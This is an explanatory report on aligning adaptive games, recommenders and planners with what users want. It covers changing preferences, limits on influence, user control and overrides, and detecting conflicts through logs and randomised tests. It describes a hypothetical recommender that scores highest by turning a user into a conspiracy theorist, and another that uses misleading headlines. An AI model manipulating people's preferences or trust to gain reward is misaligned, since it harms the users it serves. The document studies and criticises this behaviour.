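Another reply is to make the system uncertain about people's errors as well as their goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person by both their tastes and the noise in their choices. This guards against overconfidence, but it still assumes that both sides know how tastes and noise are distributed. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how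 to solve assistance games without assuming that people are fully rational, though the robot still needs some model of how they behave.

The objection is therefore more a reason for caution than a refutation. A rough model can be good enough to help, as it was in *Minecraft*, where a wrong block was easy to see and remove. In a planner that books flights, the same degree of error would justify asking the user more questions and taking fewer unprompted actions.

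### Preferences that the system can change

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that $\theta$ stays the same throughout the game. But a player's tastes may shift over months, and a system that had become almost certain of the old ones would adapt slowly. *Vision* (2026) suggests that an assistant should become more uncertain again when preferences change or the user enters an unfamiliar situation, and should repeat an answered question only if there is evidence of a change. This would help a system follow changes in preferences, including any that the system itself may cause.

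Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the model to cover this. In their version, the person's preferences at each step, $\theta_t$, are part of the situation that the system's actions can alter:

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In one of their examples, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values seeing them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values them at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, and doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore scores highest by changing Bob's preferences, although he objects at the start.

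It is tempting to reply that the system should respect Bob's original wishes. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
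| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Can favour making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can lock people in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave little for the system to do |
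| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | All those the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

A short planning horizon does not reliably prevent bad influence. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the first step reduces its reward by 100. But it will choose misleading headlines that attract a click now and destroy the reader's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

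The last objective in the table allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system must therefore do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also observe that the mathematics cannot show whether a change is good. The numbers would be the same if the system showed Bob difficult music that he would learn to love instead of conspiracy theories, and he might be grateful for that change.

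The player who asked for hard matches raises the same problem. A system that served only the initial request would keep the matches hard after the player had sincerely lost interest in improving, while one that served final preferences could supply easy matches until the player was content with them. Better inference would not settle which preferences to serve, because Carroll and colleagues' results hold even when the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how each action would change them. Their examples are deliberately simple and show what could go wrong, without measuring how often it does. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, noting that people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

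### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran consider the rule of unambiguous benefit too conservative to be useful, since all interaction influences people to some degree. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not set the person's short-term wants against their longer-term goals, identity and values.
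- The person should endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
- It should change their preferences only within limits.
- It should not make them more mistaken about facts that affect what they want.
- It should preserve their options when it is unsure what they want.

The fourth constraint bears directly on hidden difficulty adjustment, which can give players a false idea of their own skill. The second has a weakness that Carroll and colleagues identified in final preferences: a system could satisfy it by changing the person until they approved. The third is meant to limit such changes. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, such as a version that intervenes as little as possible. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the two at time $t$, the system must satisfy

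$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but as written it caps only the size of the gap, so the whole gap could open in one step. The first limit counts a lasting change again in every period. If a chess program gives someone a slightly stronger taste for difficult games, and this gap of 0.02 on some scale lasts, the total after 50 weeks is 1.0, the same as for a gap of 0.5 that vanished after two weeks. Any permanent change, even one the person was glad of, would eventually exceed a fixed budget.

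Kanwal and Tran's paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, and it doesn't settle how to measure preferences, where to set the limits or which baseline to use. The choice of baseline can determine how a system is judged. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, since a good tutor also changes what pupils care about. A game might be compared with a version that never adapts, or with whatever the player would otherwise have done that evening. Kanwal and Tran also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a planner used for one trip would need much less scrutiny than a game that adapts to the same player every night for years.

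## Letting users set, see and override the adaptation

Users may prefer to decide for themselves, however well a system infers what they want. Games and planning tools can let them do this in several ways, but even a long menu of settings may leave out the control they need.

### Three separate powers

Setting the objective means deciding what the system optimizes for, such as a certain failure rate or the cheapest trip. Seeing the adaptation means being able to find out what the system is doing and why. Overriding it means rejecting or changing something the system proposed or did. All three are called "user control", but a user can have any one without the others, as the table shows for a shooting game that adjusts its enemies and a program that books business trips.

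| The user's only power | Adaptive shooting game | Travel-booking program |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | The player picks a target failure rate. The game then changes the enemies without notice, and the player cannot undo a change. | The traveller picks "cheapest" or "fastest". The program buys a non-refundable ticket without showing the alternatives. |
| Seeing | A message explains that enemies now shoot less accurately because the player died three times. The player cannot refuse the help or change the target. | The employer has fixed the objective as "cheapest". The program lists the flights it compared, and the traveller has to take the one it chose. |
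| Overriding | The player can restart any fight with the original enemies, but never learns whether the game had changed them or what failure rate it aims for. | The program proposes one flight and gives no reason. The traveller can decline it and get another proposal. |

The difference between seeing, overriding and setting the adaptation matters for the player seeking mastery, who fails seven attempts in ten while the controller aims for four. Seeing the controller lower the difficulty would not stop it from doing so. An override restores the original difficulty, but the controller lowers it again after another seven failures. Raising the target to seven failures in ten would stop the controller from lowering the difficulty.

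*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) divides alignment by the stages of a task. In specification alignment, the user describes the outcome they want, checks how the system has interpreted the description, and corrects the interpretation. Process alignment concerns how the system produces the outcome, and includes letting the user observe and control the steps. Evaluation alignment means helping the user check and understand the result. A coding assistant asked for a to-do list app could restate the features it plans to include, name the software libraries it will use, and run the finished app for the user to try.

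These categories don't match the three powers one to one. Choosing the objective belongs to specification, but there is something to see at every stage, and a user can override a single step or reject the finished result. Terry and colleagues accept that a system may act first and check afterwards when the result is as easy to edit as the request. If an action is costly or irreversible, they want the user to be able to check the system's interpretation first. By that standard, a game can weaken an enemy and offer to undo it, but the booking program should show the flight before it pays.

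Their scheme covers people who use an AI for a particular task, so it barely addresses operators whose aims differ from the user's. A player could set a game's difficulty, watch every adjustment and confirm that each level was as requested, and still not know that the company had chosen which settings to offer in order to lengthen play.

### Difficulty choices in games

*How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of setting a game's difficulty. Players chose a level from a menu, the game adjusted itself to their performance, or players made the choice within the game's world. The third approach was an idea of the designer Jenova Chen, who worried that menus would break players' absorption.

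In their first experiment, 40 people played a game in which a bird flaps upwards, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. Half used a gamepad and half flapped their arms in front of a motion sensor. Everyone tried all three methods, in one-minute rounds. The embedded choice was the length of a jetpack boost at the start of the round, and longer boosts led to harder play. The second experiment had 18 participants and used Chen's own game *fl0w*, in which a small organism eats its way through layers of fluid. Eating a red item took the player down to a harder layer, and eating a blue one took them back up.

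Smeddinck and colleagues measured autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice, and enjoyment, both on scales from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Measure | Embedded choice | Menu | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird game | Autonomy | 3.07 | 2.90 | 2.68 |
| Bird game | Enjoyment | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| *fl0w* | Autonomy | 3.06 | 3.17 | 2.84 |
| *fl0w* | Enjoyment | 3.67 | 3.82 | 3.64 |

Players felt the least autonomy under automatic adjustment in both games. The difference was statistically significant compared with the embedded choice in the bird game and with the menu in *fl0w*. Enjoyment and immersion hardly changed, so the results did not support Chen's worry about menus. Embedding the choice had a drawback in *fl0w*, where players had to chase the right item to change layers. They rated the effort at 8.3 out of 20, compared with 6.0 for the menu.

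In interviews after the bird game, three-quarters of the players said they liked being able to change settings. But only 22 of the 40 clearly said they noticed their choices making a difference, and nine spoke well of automatic adjustment while six spoke badly of it. Many people apparently want the choice even when it adds little to their enjoyment. Both games were simple and the sessions short, so the results may not apply to a game played for a month, where a badly chosen difficulty has more time to spoil the player's enjoyment.

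*Celeste*, a demanding 2018 game about climbing a mountain, gives players much finer control. Its Assist Mode lets them slow the game down, climb without tiring, dash more often in mid-air, become invincible or skip a chapter. None of these settings adapts automatically, so players decide what is too hard and change only that. Somebody with slow reactions can reduce the speed and still has to work out every jump. Players who want the full challenge can leave the mode off, and nobody mistakes assistance for improvement, as can happen when adjustments are hidden. But players have to work out for themselves why they are struggling, which would have been hard for those in the Atari study who misunderstood how *Word Zapper* worked.

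A system can also combine what players say with how they perform. In *PADS*, Yun, Trevino and colleagues (2010) asked people two questions before a robot shooting game: how many years they had played games, and whether they played for challenge, victory or both. Every minute, the program scored the player's recent performance and moved between easy, moderate and difficult settings when the score crossed a threshold set by those answers. A player of modest experience who wanted challenge could reach the difficult setting sooner than an equally experienced player who wanted to win. The simple controller cannot distinguish a player seeking mastery from a tired one in this way.

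Fifty of the 57 participants preferred the adaptive version to the fixed easy and fixed difficult ones, and they rated it 7.1 out of 9 for entertainment, compared with 6.2 and 6.3. The experiment's design weakens this evidence. Everyone played the adaptive version last, after practising on the others. The adaptive version also spent 53 per cent of the time on the moderate setting, which was not available as a fixed mode, so people may have liked moderate difficulty rather than adaptation. No version adapted to performance alone, so the experiment cannot show whether asking about goals helped.

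Yun and colleagues did not tell participants that their answers would affect the game, for fear of changing how they played. The players therefore supplied a preference without setting, seeing or overriding the adaptation. Asking why someone generally plays games also doesn't show what they want from a particular session.

### Choosing among routes

Planners can offer a richer choice than easy, medium or hard, because they can work out several plans and show how they differ. In interactive multi-objective optimisation, the program looks for plans that do well on several criteria, and the user steers the search by reacting to what it finds. If $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are criteria for which lower is better, plan $a$ dominates plan $b$ when

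$$f_i(a) \le f_i(b) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and } f_i(a) < f_i(b) \text{ for at least one } i.$$

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan dominates it, which means that any plan that is better on one criterion is worse on another.

| Route | Time | Cost | Comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 50 minutes | $9 | 2 |
| Ring road | 60 minutes | $4 | 3 |
| Coast road | 75 minutes | $5 | 5 |
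| Through the old town | 65 minutes | $5 | 2 |

The ring road beats the old town on all three criteria, so the program drops the old town. The three remaining routes are Pareto-optimal, because each is best on at least one criterion. Ranking them depends on how much the driver cares about each criterion.

An ordinary planner would choose a route using fixed weights. If it counts each dollar as two minutes and subtracts four minutes for each point of comfort, the motorway scores 60, the ring road 56 and the coast road 65, so it picks the ring road, which has the lowest score. An interactive planner can start with the same suggestion. The driver replies that it is Sunday, that an hour and twenty minutes would be fine, and that they would like a nicer drive. The program then looks for the most comfortable route within 80 minutes and offers the coast road, showing that it is two points more comfortable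 than the ring road but takes 15 minutes longer and costs a dollar more. If that seems too much, the driver can lower the limit to 70 minutes and return to the ring road.

By accepting, the driver gives up the equivalent of 17 minutes for two points of comfort, so each point is worth at least 8.5 minutes to them, more than twice the planner's default. Many people could say which of two drives they prefer, though few could have stated that figure in advance. The driver may value comfort this much only on Sundays.

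Sliders for the weights can hide good plans. Suppose three routes differ only in time and cost: 40 minutes for $10, 60 minutes for $2, and 52 minutes for $7. All are Pareto-optimal. If a dollar counts as $w$ minutes, the 52-minute route beats the first only when $w$ is above 4, and the second only when $w$ is below 1.6, so no slider position selects it. Yet it is the only route that suits a driver with $8 who has to arrive within 55 minutes. Letting users set limits, as the Sunday driver did, avoids this problem.

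Whether a plan is Pareto-optimal depends only on the listed criteria. If a route past a bakery in the old town is worse than another route on all of those criteria, the program discards it, and a driver who wanted to stop there never sees it. Adding criteria helps, but it also leaves the user with more plans to compare, because each plan is more likely to beat every other plan on at least one criterion.

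### Letting people modify a forecast

The best-known experiments on overrides concern forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) wanted to reduce people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know is imperfect, even when it outperforms them. They asked participants to predict how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model was available, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

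When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could adjust the forecasts. In that experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, 71 per cent when they could adjust them by 10 or by 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when they could adjust them by only 2.

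In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who chose to make limited adjustments to the model's forecasts were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted the forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement by 24.5. Because participants chose their own methods, the groups may have differed in other ways. But Dietvorst and colleagues had randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall. After the first round, people whose adjustments had been limited were about as satisfied as those who had adjusted freely.

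Dietvorst and colleagues present this as good news for managers who want employees to use algorithms, but it also gives reason to doubt that acceptance shows a system respects its users. A change of 2 percentiles can barely correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, yet the option to make one persuaded almost as many people to use the algorithm as the option to make a change five times as large. An operator could offer a slider with hardly any effect and gain much of the goodwill that real control would bring.

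The effect on acceptance has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of the 180 people who had to choose whether to use the model, 51 per cent did so when they could not change its predictions and 74 per cent when they could change them by up to 50 bicycles. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, confirmed the original result only in part. They found that people were less reluctant when they could choose the algorithm that trained the model, but not when they could change its inputs. Letting people control both the training and the final forecast worked no better than letting them control either alone.

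Bohlen and colleagues also tested the effect of seeing how the model worked separately from the effect of being able to override it. They gave half the participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the graphs, 64 per cent chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, but reliably detecting an effect of that size would have taken nearly 1,300 participants, and the study had 280. Acceptance is an odd test of transparency in any case, because a clear view of a system should sometimes lead people to reject it.

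### When overrides make things worse

Letting people correct a system is useful only if they correct the right things. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same student-ranking task but let 292 participants choose between equally accurate recommendations from the model and from another person. Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged. Being able to adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points, and participants also felt more confident in their predictions.

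However, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants changed recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and by smaller amounts. They had little means of spotting the model's worst mistakes, because they received no feedback on their own accuracy and knew nothing about the students that the model did not.

Users of a planner often know things that are missing from its data. A delivery driver may know that a loading bay is closed, and a Sunday driver knows whether they want to see the sea. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Even without such information, people can do reasonably well when they choose between options instead of editing one. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that people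 who select a forecasting model do not always find the best one but are often good at avoiding the worst. This favours showing a driver a few distinct routes over asking them to redraw one.

Overriding software because of a factual mistake is different from overriding it because of an unusual preference. Software could warn the couriers in Shanghai, who preferred short distances to quick routes, that their chosen route will add 20 minutes. If a courier still wants that route, perhaps because parking is easier, the choice reflects a preference rather than a mistake about the time. An employer may have good reason to refuse, but the dispute is then about whose objective should take priority.

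### Effort and defaults

Setting, seeing and overriding an adaptation all take some effort. A commuter who dislikes a toll bridge could reject it each morning, about 250 times a year, or choose "avoid tolls" once. The setting saves a lot of effort, but it won't suit the commuter on a day when they are late and would gladly pay. Similarly, a game that asks about difficulty before every fight may be more tiring than one that occasionally gets it wrong, so the earlier analysis of the value of asking in assistance games also gives a reason to limit how many choices to offer. Zhu and Ontañón warn of decision fatigue and repeat designers' lore that people will fight for choices if they have none but intensely dislike having too many.

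Many people leave settings alone. Zhu and Ontañón cite an experiment in which users of a recommendation service could choose the algorithm that made their recommendations, and 25 per cent used the feature. The others may have been content, not noticed the feature, or thought it not worth the trouble, so keeping a default is no better evidence of a user's preference than continuing to play.

If three-quarters of users never change a setting, whoever picks the default picks the objective for most of them. An operator can choose the default that suits it and still truthfully say that anyone can change it. *Celeste* keeps Assist Mode off until the player turns it on. This suits a studio that wants people to meet the full challenge first, but a struggling player who never opens the menu gets no help. Asking everyone once, with no option preselected, would remove the default, though some people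 would rather not answer.

Hiding the adaptation also saves effort, and Zhu and Ontañón describe an old design doctrine that users should not notice it. They doubt that this suits adaptive systems, because people who don't know a system adapts often can't make full use of it, and those who know but can't see how it works invent wrong explanations. A player who blames bad luck for a run of hard levels won't look for the difficulty setting. But a player who can see the exact rule can exploit it, for instance by losing on purpose. A game could get most of the benefit of transparency by announcing each change and letting the player reverse it, without publishing the thresholds. Each reversal would also give the operator some evidence that the adjustment was wrong.

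### One player's choice in a shared match

Slowing down a single-player game affects only the person playing, but in a shared match the same setting would slow down every player. Even an aid given to one player, such as help with aiming, changes the match for that player's opponents. Zhu and Ontañón list personalising shared play among the problems that need more research.

Suppose four friends play a cooperative game against computer-controlled enemies. Three want to fail 30 per cent of fights, and the fourth, who enjoys a struggle, wants to fail 70 per cent. If the game averages their requests, the target is 40 per cent, which nobody asked for. The fourth player can also raise the average to 47.5 per cent by asking for 100. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, because it stays at 30 per cent whatever the fourth player requests, but then that player's request has no effect.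 The friends could take turns, or the game could send tougher enemies after the player who wants them, as long as those enemies leave the others alone.

Strangers can also play separately, using labelled playlists like those in *Black Ops 7* to choose a kind of match without imposing it on others. But each new playlist divides the pool of players, so waits grow longer and opponents become harder to match. People who share a plan can't separate this way. If one school in Boston overrides its new starting time, its buses are late for the next school, and families there are affected by a decision they had no part in.

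## Detecting a conflict in a running system

Operators can search records of user overrides for signs that a system is giving people plans or adjustments they do not want. Many also log quitting, undone actions, complaints and survey answers. These records are only indirect evidence of a conflict, because they show how users reacted to the outcome they got, not whether they would have preferred another.

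### What each signal measures

| Signal | Preference it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Revealed | People also reject good plans by mistake, and accept bad ones to save effort |
| Undo | Revealed, once the user has seen the result | Many results are irreversible, or show their faults too late |
| Quitting | Revealed | People stop because they are tired, and stay because they have no alternative |
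| Repeated request | Stated | The system may have misunderstood or forgotten the request |
| Complaint | Stated | Few users complain, and they may blame the wrong cause |
| Survey | Stated, or closer to reflective if it comes later | Answers depend on who replies and what they believe about the system |
| Physiological measure | None directly | Excitement and annoyance can look alike |
| Randomised comparison | Depends on what the operator measures | An average can hide a group that is worse off |

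An undo is usually better informed than an override because the user has already experienced the system's choice. A player who fights enemies the system has weakened and then restores the original ones has tried both. But a driver who took the motorway and missed the view cannot undo the trip, so a low undo rate is weak evidence of satisfaction when people cannot reverse the system's choice.

Repeated requests are an unusual sign of conflict because the user states what is wrong. If a traveller asks three times for a later lunch, the operator knows the lunch time is the problem, but must still find out whether the planner's objective favours an early lunch or the planner lost track of the request, as trip planners often do in long conversations.

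Physiological measures, such as the heart rates that Hunicke and Chapman planned to record, are the hardest to interpret, and the equipment can be impractical. Jarma Montoya and colleagues recorded brain activity with a 64-channel headset in a soundproof, electrically isolated cabin, which an operator could not do in users' homes. They also had players talk through recordings of their own sessions, a method that would be easier to adopt. An operator could use it with a small sample of users to find out what a pause or a sudden exit meant.

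*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system watch for reactions such as facial expressions and sounds, and switch to different behaviour when they suggest that the user is unhappy. Users would not have to fill in forms. The method depends on the system being able to tell reactions to its own behaviour from reactions to something else, and the paper reports no experiment that tests this. A player may scowl after losing a match because the game was unfair, because they made a silly mistake or because the phone rang. A striving player may scowl throughout a session without wanting anything to change. As Harland and colleagues acknowledge, the method also works only after the system has done something unwelcome.

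### What an override count hides

Suppose that a planner makes 1,000 plans, and 100 of them conflict with what users want. Users override 60 per cent of those. They also override 10 per cent of the other 900, because they misread the plan, press the wrong button or are curious about the alternatives. That makes 60 + 90 = 150 overrides. Only 40 per cent of these overrides indicate a real conflict, and a system that looks only at overrides misses the 40 conflicts that users didn't override.

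The trend in overrides can be as misleading as the total. In the second row below, the planner has improved and produces only 20 conflicts. In the third, the planner is no better, but users have become resigned to it and override only 20 per cent of the plans they dislike.

| Situation | Conflicts | Overrides | Share of overrides that mark a conflict | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 150 | 40% | 40 |
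| Better planner | 20 | 110 | 11% | 8 |
| Resigned users | 100 | 110 | 18% | 80 |

Overrides fall from 150 to 110 whether the planner has improved or users have given up on correcting it, so an operator that watched only this number could mistake resignation for success. The operator could distinguish the two by asking users about a random sample of the plans they accepted. In a sample of 100, it would find about one conflict if the planner had improved and about nine if users had given up.

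### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Medical researchers have done reviews of this kind. When a doctor orders a drug, decision-support software checks the order against a set of rules and displays an alert if, for example, the dose looks too high. The doctor overrides the alert by leaving the order unchanged.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as text beside the order, and doctors could ignore them without giving a reason. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor had responded well.

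| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert did not suit the patient | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The reviewers considered 340 of the 355 overrides justified, or 96 per cent. This is weak evidence of the doctors' good judgement, because about 93 per cent of the alerts were wrong for the patient, and doctors who overrode alerts at random would have been right nearly as often. The doctors did discriminate to some extent, since they overrode about half of the valid alerts and nearly all of the others.

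The hospital's log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as followed, but the totals imply that doctors actually overrode about 155 of these. They removed the order and then placed the same one again for the same patient within 48 hours, which Park and colleagues counted as an override. A few of those patients' conditions may have changed enough in the meantime to justify a new decision. Planning tools can have the same logging problem. A driver who accepts a route but leaves it at the first junction will look satisfied if the log ends at the acceptance.

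Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so these figures do not apply to alerts in general. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal before they discussed the cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 on whether doctors had responded well.

How often doctors override computerized alerts, and how often they are right to, varies widely between hospitals and kinds of alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. In one of these studies, of outpatient practices, they approved 92 per cent of overrides of allergy alerts but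 only 12 per cent of overrides of drug interaction alerts. An operator who learns what overrides mean for one kind of proposal therefore cannot assume that they mean the same for another. For example, a planner's users might have good reason to reject its restaurant suggestions but not its traffic estimates.

Doctors' most common reasons for overrides were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers can check such reasons against the patient's record, so an override with a reason is much more useful than one without. All five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug effects when the overrides were inappropriate.

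Reviewers in these studies judged what was good for the patient, not what the doctor wanted. That makes sense in medicine, but a panel of experts cannot decide whether a driver would rather see the sea without someone asking the driver.

### Players told of adaptation that was not there

People's answers about an adaptive system depend partly on what they believe it does. In the first of two experiments in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) asked 21 students to play two 20-minute rounds of the survival game *Don't Starve*. They told the students that in one round an adaptive AI would adjust the game world to their performance. In fact, the game generated a random map in both rounds and never adapted.

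Players averaged 119.9 out of 155 on an immersion questionnaire for the supposedly adaptive round and 111.9 for the other. Eleven found the "adaptive" round harder, ten found it easier, and nobody found the two equally hard. The random maps differed, and players attributed the differences to the AI. One wrote that it "put me into a safer environment", another that it "produced monsters that then killed me".

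Players who know that two rounds are supposed to differ may look for differences, or give the answer the researchers seem to want. Denisova and Cairns therefore ran a second experiment in which 40 new people played only one round, and told half of them about the AI. Immersion again averaged about eight points higher in the group that was told (124.2 against 116.0). That group also agreed more strongly that the game changed when they did too well or too badly (an average of 3.2 out of 5 against 1.9). The paper states that they enjoyed the game more as well, but its printed averages show the opposite, and the difference was not statistically significant.

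These experiments did not compare imagined adaptation with real adaptation. Denisova and Cairns (2019) did, in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*. They gave 120 people a shooting game with a 90-second timer. For half of the players, the timer ran faster or slower depending on how well they were doing. Within each half, they told a third of the players nothing about this, a third that the timer adapted, and a third how it adapted. The adaptation and the information each increased immersion, and neither altered the effect of the other.

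The information also changed how people played. Players told only that the timer adapted averaged 408 points, compared with 336 for those told nothing, although the timer actually adapted for only half of each group. Some players who knew the details tried to win extra time by shooting more enemies. Players' beliefs about a system can therefore distort an operator's logs as well as its survey results.

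In another experiment, 60 people played a Halloween game for two ten-minute sessions. The effect of being told about an adaptation was still present at the end, but nobody knows whether it would last a month.

An operator that announces a clever new feature and then sees satisfaction rise has therefore learned little about the feature. The same caution presumably applies to complaints, because a player who believes that a game cheats can see evidence of it in any run of bad luck. However, Denisova and Cairns tested only descriptions that made adaptation sound helpful or neutral. Self-reports still have some value, since the effects were modest and, if two groups hear the same description, it cannot explain differences between their answers.

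### Building a test that can reveal a conflict

A good test starts by randomly assigning some users to a version without the adaptation. This fixed version has to be a fair comparison. If the adaptive game settles around a difficulty of 0.5 for most people and the fixed one stays at 0.8, the test mainly compares moderate games with hard ones.

Both groups should also receive the same information. Denisova and Cairns recommend double-blind tests, in which neither the players nor the researchers who deal with them know who has which version. An operator can do this without deception by announcing that a test is running but not who is in which group. To measure the effect of the announcement too, it can use four groups, with and without the adaptation and with and without the announcement.

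The operator then needs a measure that the system does not optimise. If a game adapts to lengthen play, longer play shows only that the adaptation works as intended. The operator can learn more by asking people a day or a month later whether they are glad they spent the time as they did, or whether they would choose the same trip again. Their answers come closer to reflective preference than a rating that pops up after a match. The operator has to include people who have quit, since they may have the most regrets. The operator should also have a record of what people wanted at the start, because an adaptation that changes their tastes may also change the standard by which they judge it.

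Suppose that a game assigns 1,000 players to an adaptive version and 1,000 to a fixed one. In each group, 800 had said beforehand that they wanted to relax and 200 that they wanted to master the game. The results might look like this:

| Players | Weekly hours, fixed | Weekly hours, adaptive | Glad a month later, fixed | Glad a month later, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to relax | 5 | 6 | 60% | 70% |
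| Want mastery | 5 | 6 | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone | 5 | 6 | 60% | 64% |

The players who wanted mastery played longer but were less glad they had, which is the pattern a conflict should produce, even though the bottom row looks like a success on both measures. With 200 such players in each group, a 20-point gap would very rarely occur by chance. The test cannot identify which players would have been happier with the fixed version, since some who regretted their time would have regretted it with the fixed version too.

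Operators have to choose which types of user to compare before they see the results, and choose only a few. If the adaptation does nothing and an operator tests 20 types at the usual 5 per cent threshold, on average one will still look affected by chance.

In tests of shared systems, the operator may have to assign whole regions or separate pools of players instead of individuals, because a change for one user affects others. When one player gets a different opponent, so does somebody else, and a driver sent down a quiet road adds to the traffic there. Activision's matchmaking experiments used random groups, but the company reported mostly on quitting, returning and performance. It didn't include follow-up questions that could have shown whether players were later glad they had stayed.

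### The lawsuit over EA's sports games

Users who suspect a conflict cannot assign themselves to a version without the adaptation. Often they cannot even establish that one exists. Three Californians faced this difficulty in November 2020, when they sued Electronic Arts (EA) in federal court on behalf of American buyers of its sports games. Their complaint, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), covered the 2017 to 2021 versions of *Madden NFL*, *FIFA* and *NHL*.

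The case concerned Ultimate Team, a mode in which people build a team of virtual athletes with published ratings. They can buy packs with random contents to try to get better athletes. The plaintiffs alleged that EA secretly adjusted the difficulty of matches to keep people playing and spending. According to the complaint, an athlete rated 90 would sometimes perform like a weaker one, so people would underestimate their teams and buy more packs. The plaintiffs said they wanted realistic games in which skill and team strength decided the result, and would have paid less or bought nothing if they had known about the adjustments.

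If the allegation had been true, the adjustment would clearly have conflicted with a stated preference. The evidence was thin. The complaint quoted an EA patent on difficulty adjustments that are "undetectable by a user" and argued that longer play leads to more spending, but it contained no measurements from matches. The suspicion had some basis, since EA had already used hidden adjustment to increase play in a mobile puzzle game. However, a patent and a motive do not show that a company used the method in a particular product.

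The plaintiffs said that they would find it impossible to determine whether future versions adjusted the difficulty unless a court made EA stop or disclose the practice. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in a team's win rate from 50 to 45 per cent after a purchase, an outside observer would need about 1,600 matches before purchases and 1,600 after, against comparable opponents. Even then, the difference might come from something else that changed at the same time, such as the matchmaking.

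EA called the claims baseless, and the plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed the case on 11 February 2021, as PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped* reports. In its statement *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA said it had given the plaintiffs detailed technical information and access to its engineers, and that this confirmed Ultimate Team used no difficulty adjustment or scripting. EA acknowledged owning the patent but said the technology had never been in *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL* and never would be.

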